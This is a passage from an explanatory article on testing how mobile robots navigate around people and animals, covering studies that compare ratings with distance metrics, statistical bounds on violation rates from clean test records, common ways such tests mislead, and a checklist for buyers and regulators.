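The first of the three programs was the worst, though a tester who looked only at distance would have picked it because it kept the robot farthest from people. It tended to stop in the middle of the turn just as the person appeared. Everyone gave it the lowest possible score for naturalness, and it felt no safer than the others.

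Distance is still worth measuring, because the programs that kept farther away also tended to feel safer in two simpler scenes, one with a person walking toward the robot and one with two people crossing its path. With only five runs per program and scene, few differences were statistically significant, and the only significant one in the ratings was the low naturalness score in the narrow turn.

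*Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment, compared ratings with a larger set of metrics. Seventy people rated top-down animations of 24 real runs. The researchers grouped the runs by rating and, separately, by 11 metrics, then scored how well the groupings matched, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. All 11 metrics together scored −0.04. The best subset, which combined the robot's speed with four measures of distance and social disturbance, scored 0.54. That figure is probably too high, since it was the best of 2,047 combinations tried on only 24 runs. The researchers recommend surveys for final validation.

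### Which side of the hallway

Most experiments on passing vary one thing at a time. In *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, Ikeda, Higger and colleagues combined a social norm, perceived safety and legibility. They filmed Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, coming around a corner and meeting a person in a hallway 1.5 m wide. In the ideal video, the robot kept right, walked at 0.5 m/s and pointed its arm where it was about to go. In each of the other three, it did one thing differently. It walked down the middle, sped up to 1.3 m/s or didn't point. Online, 166 people watched the videos and ranked them.

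People ranked the ideal video best, the one with the robot in the middle of the hallway worst, and the other two about the same. They also felt the robot in the middle was less safe than the fast one, so a designer who wants a robot to seem safe should probably correct its position in the hallway before its speed.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of breaking the norm from the effect of distance. A robot half a meter wide in the middle of that hallway leaves half a meter on either side, so viewers may have disliked how close it came as much as its breaking the custom. They had also just watched a video of people keeping right, which would have reminded them of the norm. They watched at home and never had to pass the robot in person. Ikeda and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test all eight combinations of the three features, which would show more clearly how the features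 interact.

### Supervised use and incident reports

In the last stage, the robot does its real job while someone nearby can stop it. The team keeps counting violations and opportunities. It also needs reports of things that sensors may not detect, such as a near miss, a resident who has started avoiding the hallway, or a dog that won't go into the kitchen. Guests and passers-by should be able to file a report without an account or an app.

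The team should decide before the trial what will stop it. One reasonable rule is that any injury, or any violation that could easily have caused one, stops every robot running the same software until someone finds the cause. Milder violations can wait for a weekly review. If the team sets this threshold after the first incident, it will be under pressure to keep the trial going.

### What a clean record proves

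Suppose a robot passes a dog 300 times without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of n clean passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a robot passes a family dog 300 times in testing without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is about 1%. A home robot that passes the dog 20 times a day makes 7,300 passes a year, so a 1% rate would mean about 73 violations.

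| Clean passes in a row | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 730 |
| 300 | 1% | 73 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 7 |
| 21,900 | 0.014% | 1 |

One home would need three years to collect 21,900 passes, but a hundred homes could do it in 11 days. One violation raises the upper bound on the violation rate to about 4.7/n for n passes, or 1.6% for 300 passes. The team can't just discard that run and start again. If it fixes the fault, it needs a new count for the new software.

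The same calculation shows how little a short experiment can prove. In RESONATE, one program finished all five of its runs in every scene, but its true failure rate in any single scene could still be as high as 45%. Over all 40 runs, the bound is about 7%, and it applies only to that mix of scenes.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Testing a robot 300 times with one calm Labrador reveals little about how it behaves around terriers. If the team tests ten dogs 30 times each and the main danger is that the cameras can't detect certain dogs, the sample size is ten. If the robot has no problem with any of the ten, the team can conclude only that it has trouble with fewer than about 26% of dogs.

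The more serious the harm, the lower the rate has to be. Seventy-three passes a year at 95 cm instead of 1 m would hardly matter, but running over the dog's tail even once would. Because a test can rarely show that serious harm is rare enough, a maker also needs other evidence, such as measurements showing that a collision at the robot's top speed wouldn't injure a dog. Carmakers already combine tests and arguments this way in a safety case.

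### How tests mislead

Staged scenes usually leave out rare events. If a dog chases a ball across the robot's path once in 1,000 passes, a test of 300 ordinary passes has a 74% chance of never including a chase. The team can stage the chase separately and multiply the robot's failure rate by the number of chases expected in a year. In a home with 7,300 passes a year, a robot that fails 20% of staged chases would fail about three times every two years.

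People also behave differently when they know about the test. Volunteers may trust the researchers to keep them safe, or step aside to be helpful. Francis and colleagues report that robots with a good record around their developers have collided with visitors, apparently because the developers had unknowingly learned to keep out of the way. At least some testers should therefore be people who have never seen the robot.

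Habituation can make a robot look better than it is, because people and dogs who have met it many times know what to expect. If a team tests the old software first and the new software later with the same volunteers, the new version may score higher only because the volunteers have relaxed. Varying the order between volunteers fixes this. The team should also test newcomers separately from people who have lived with the robot for a month, since a robot that people accept at first may annoy them later.

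An average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose a delivery robot meets 980 people on foot and 20 in wheelchairs, and blocks one of the people on foot and ten of the wheelchair users. Its overall blocking rate is 1.1%, but it blocks half of the wheelchair users it meets. Each group needs its own count and enough trials for a reliable estimate. Even if the robot blocked none of the 20 wheelchair users, the upper bound on its blocking rate for that group would be about 14%. RESONATE's volunteers were all between 20 and 40, so a care home can't learn much about its residents from the study's ratings.

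Finally, a robot can score well by hardly moving. When the robot in RESONATE had to overtake a walker, the simpler planner with a social cost scored 4 out of 5 for felt safety but finished only three of five runs, which took 50 seconds on average. Without the social cost, the same planner finished all five in about 14 seconds each. Test reports should give the share of runs in which the robot both did its job and followed the norm, as Zhao and colleagues do in NormAct, along with how long people had to wait for the robot.

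### A checklist for buyers, regulators and reviewers

1. Is there a written list of norms, and did the people and animal owners who will live or work around the robot help write it?
2. Does each norm have a definition of a violation that two observers would apply in the same way?
3. Does the report give the number of opportunities as well as the number of violations?
4. Did the robot have to finish its task to pass, in scenes where the easiest route broke the norm?
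5. Did the tests use the same software version, sensors and settings as the robot on offer?
6. Which failures did the simulations find, and did the maker rerun the tests after fixing them?
7. Did the volunteers include newcomers, children or older adults where relevant, and people with disabilities?
8. Are there separate results for each of these groups, and for different kinds of animals?
9. Do the report's safety claims rest on measured distances alone, or also on people's ratings and animals' reactions?
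10. What is the upper bound on the rate of serious violations, and how many would that allow in a year of normal use?
11. Who can stop the robot, who receives incident reports, and what would make the maker withdraw it?
12. Can an outside reviewer see the raw recordings, including those of failed runs?
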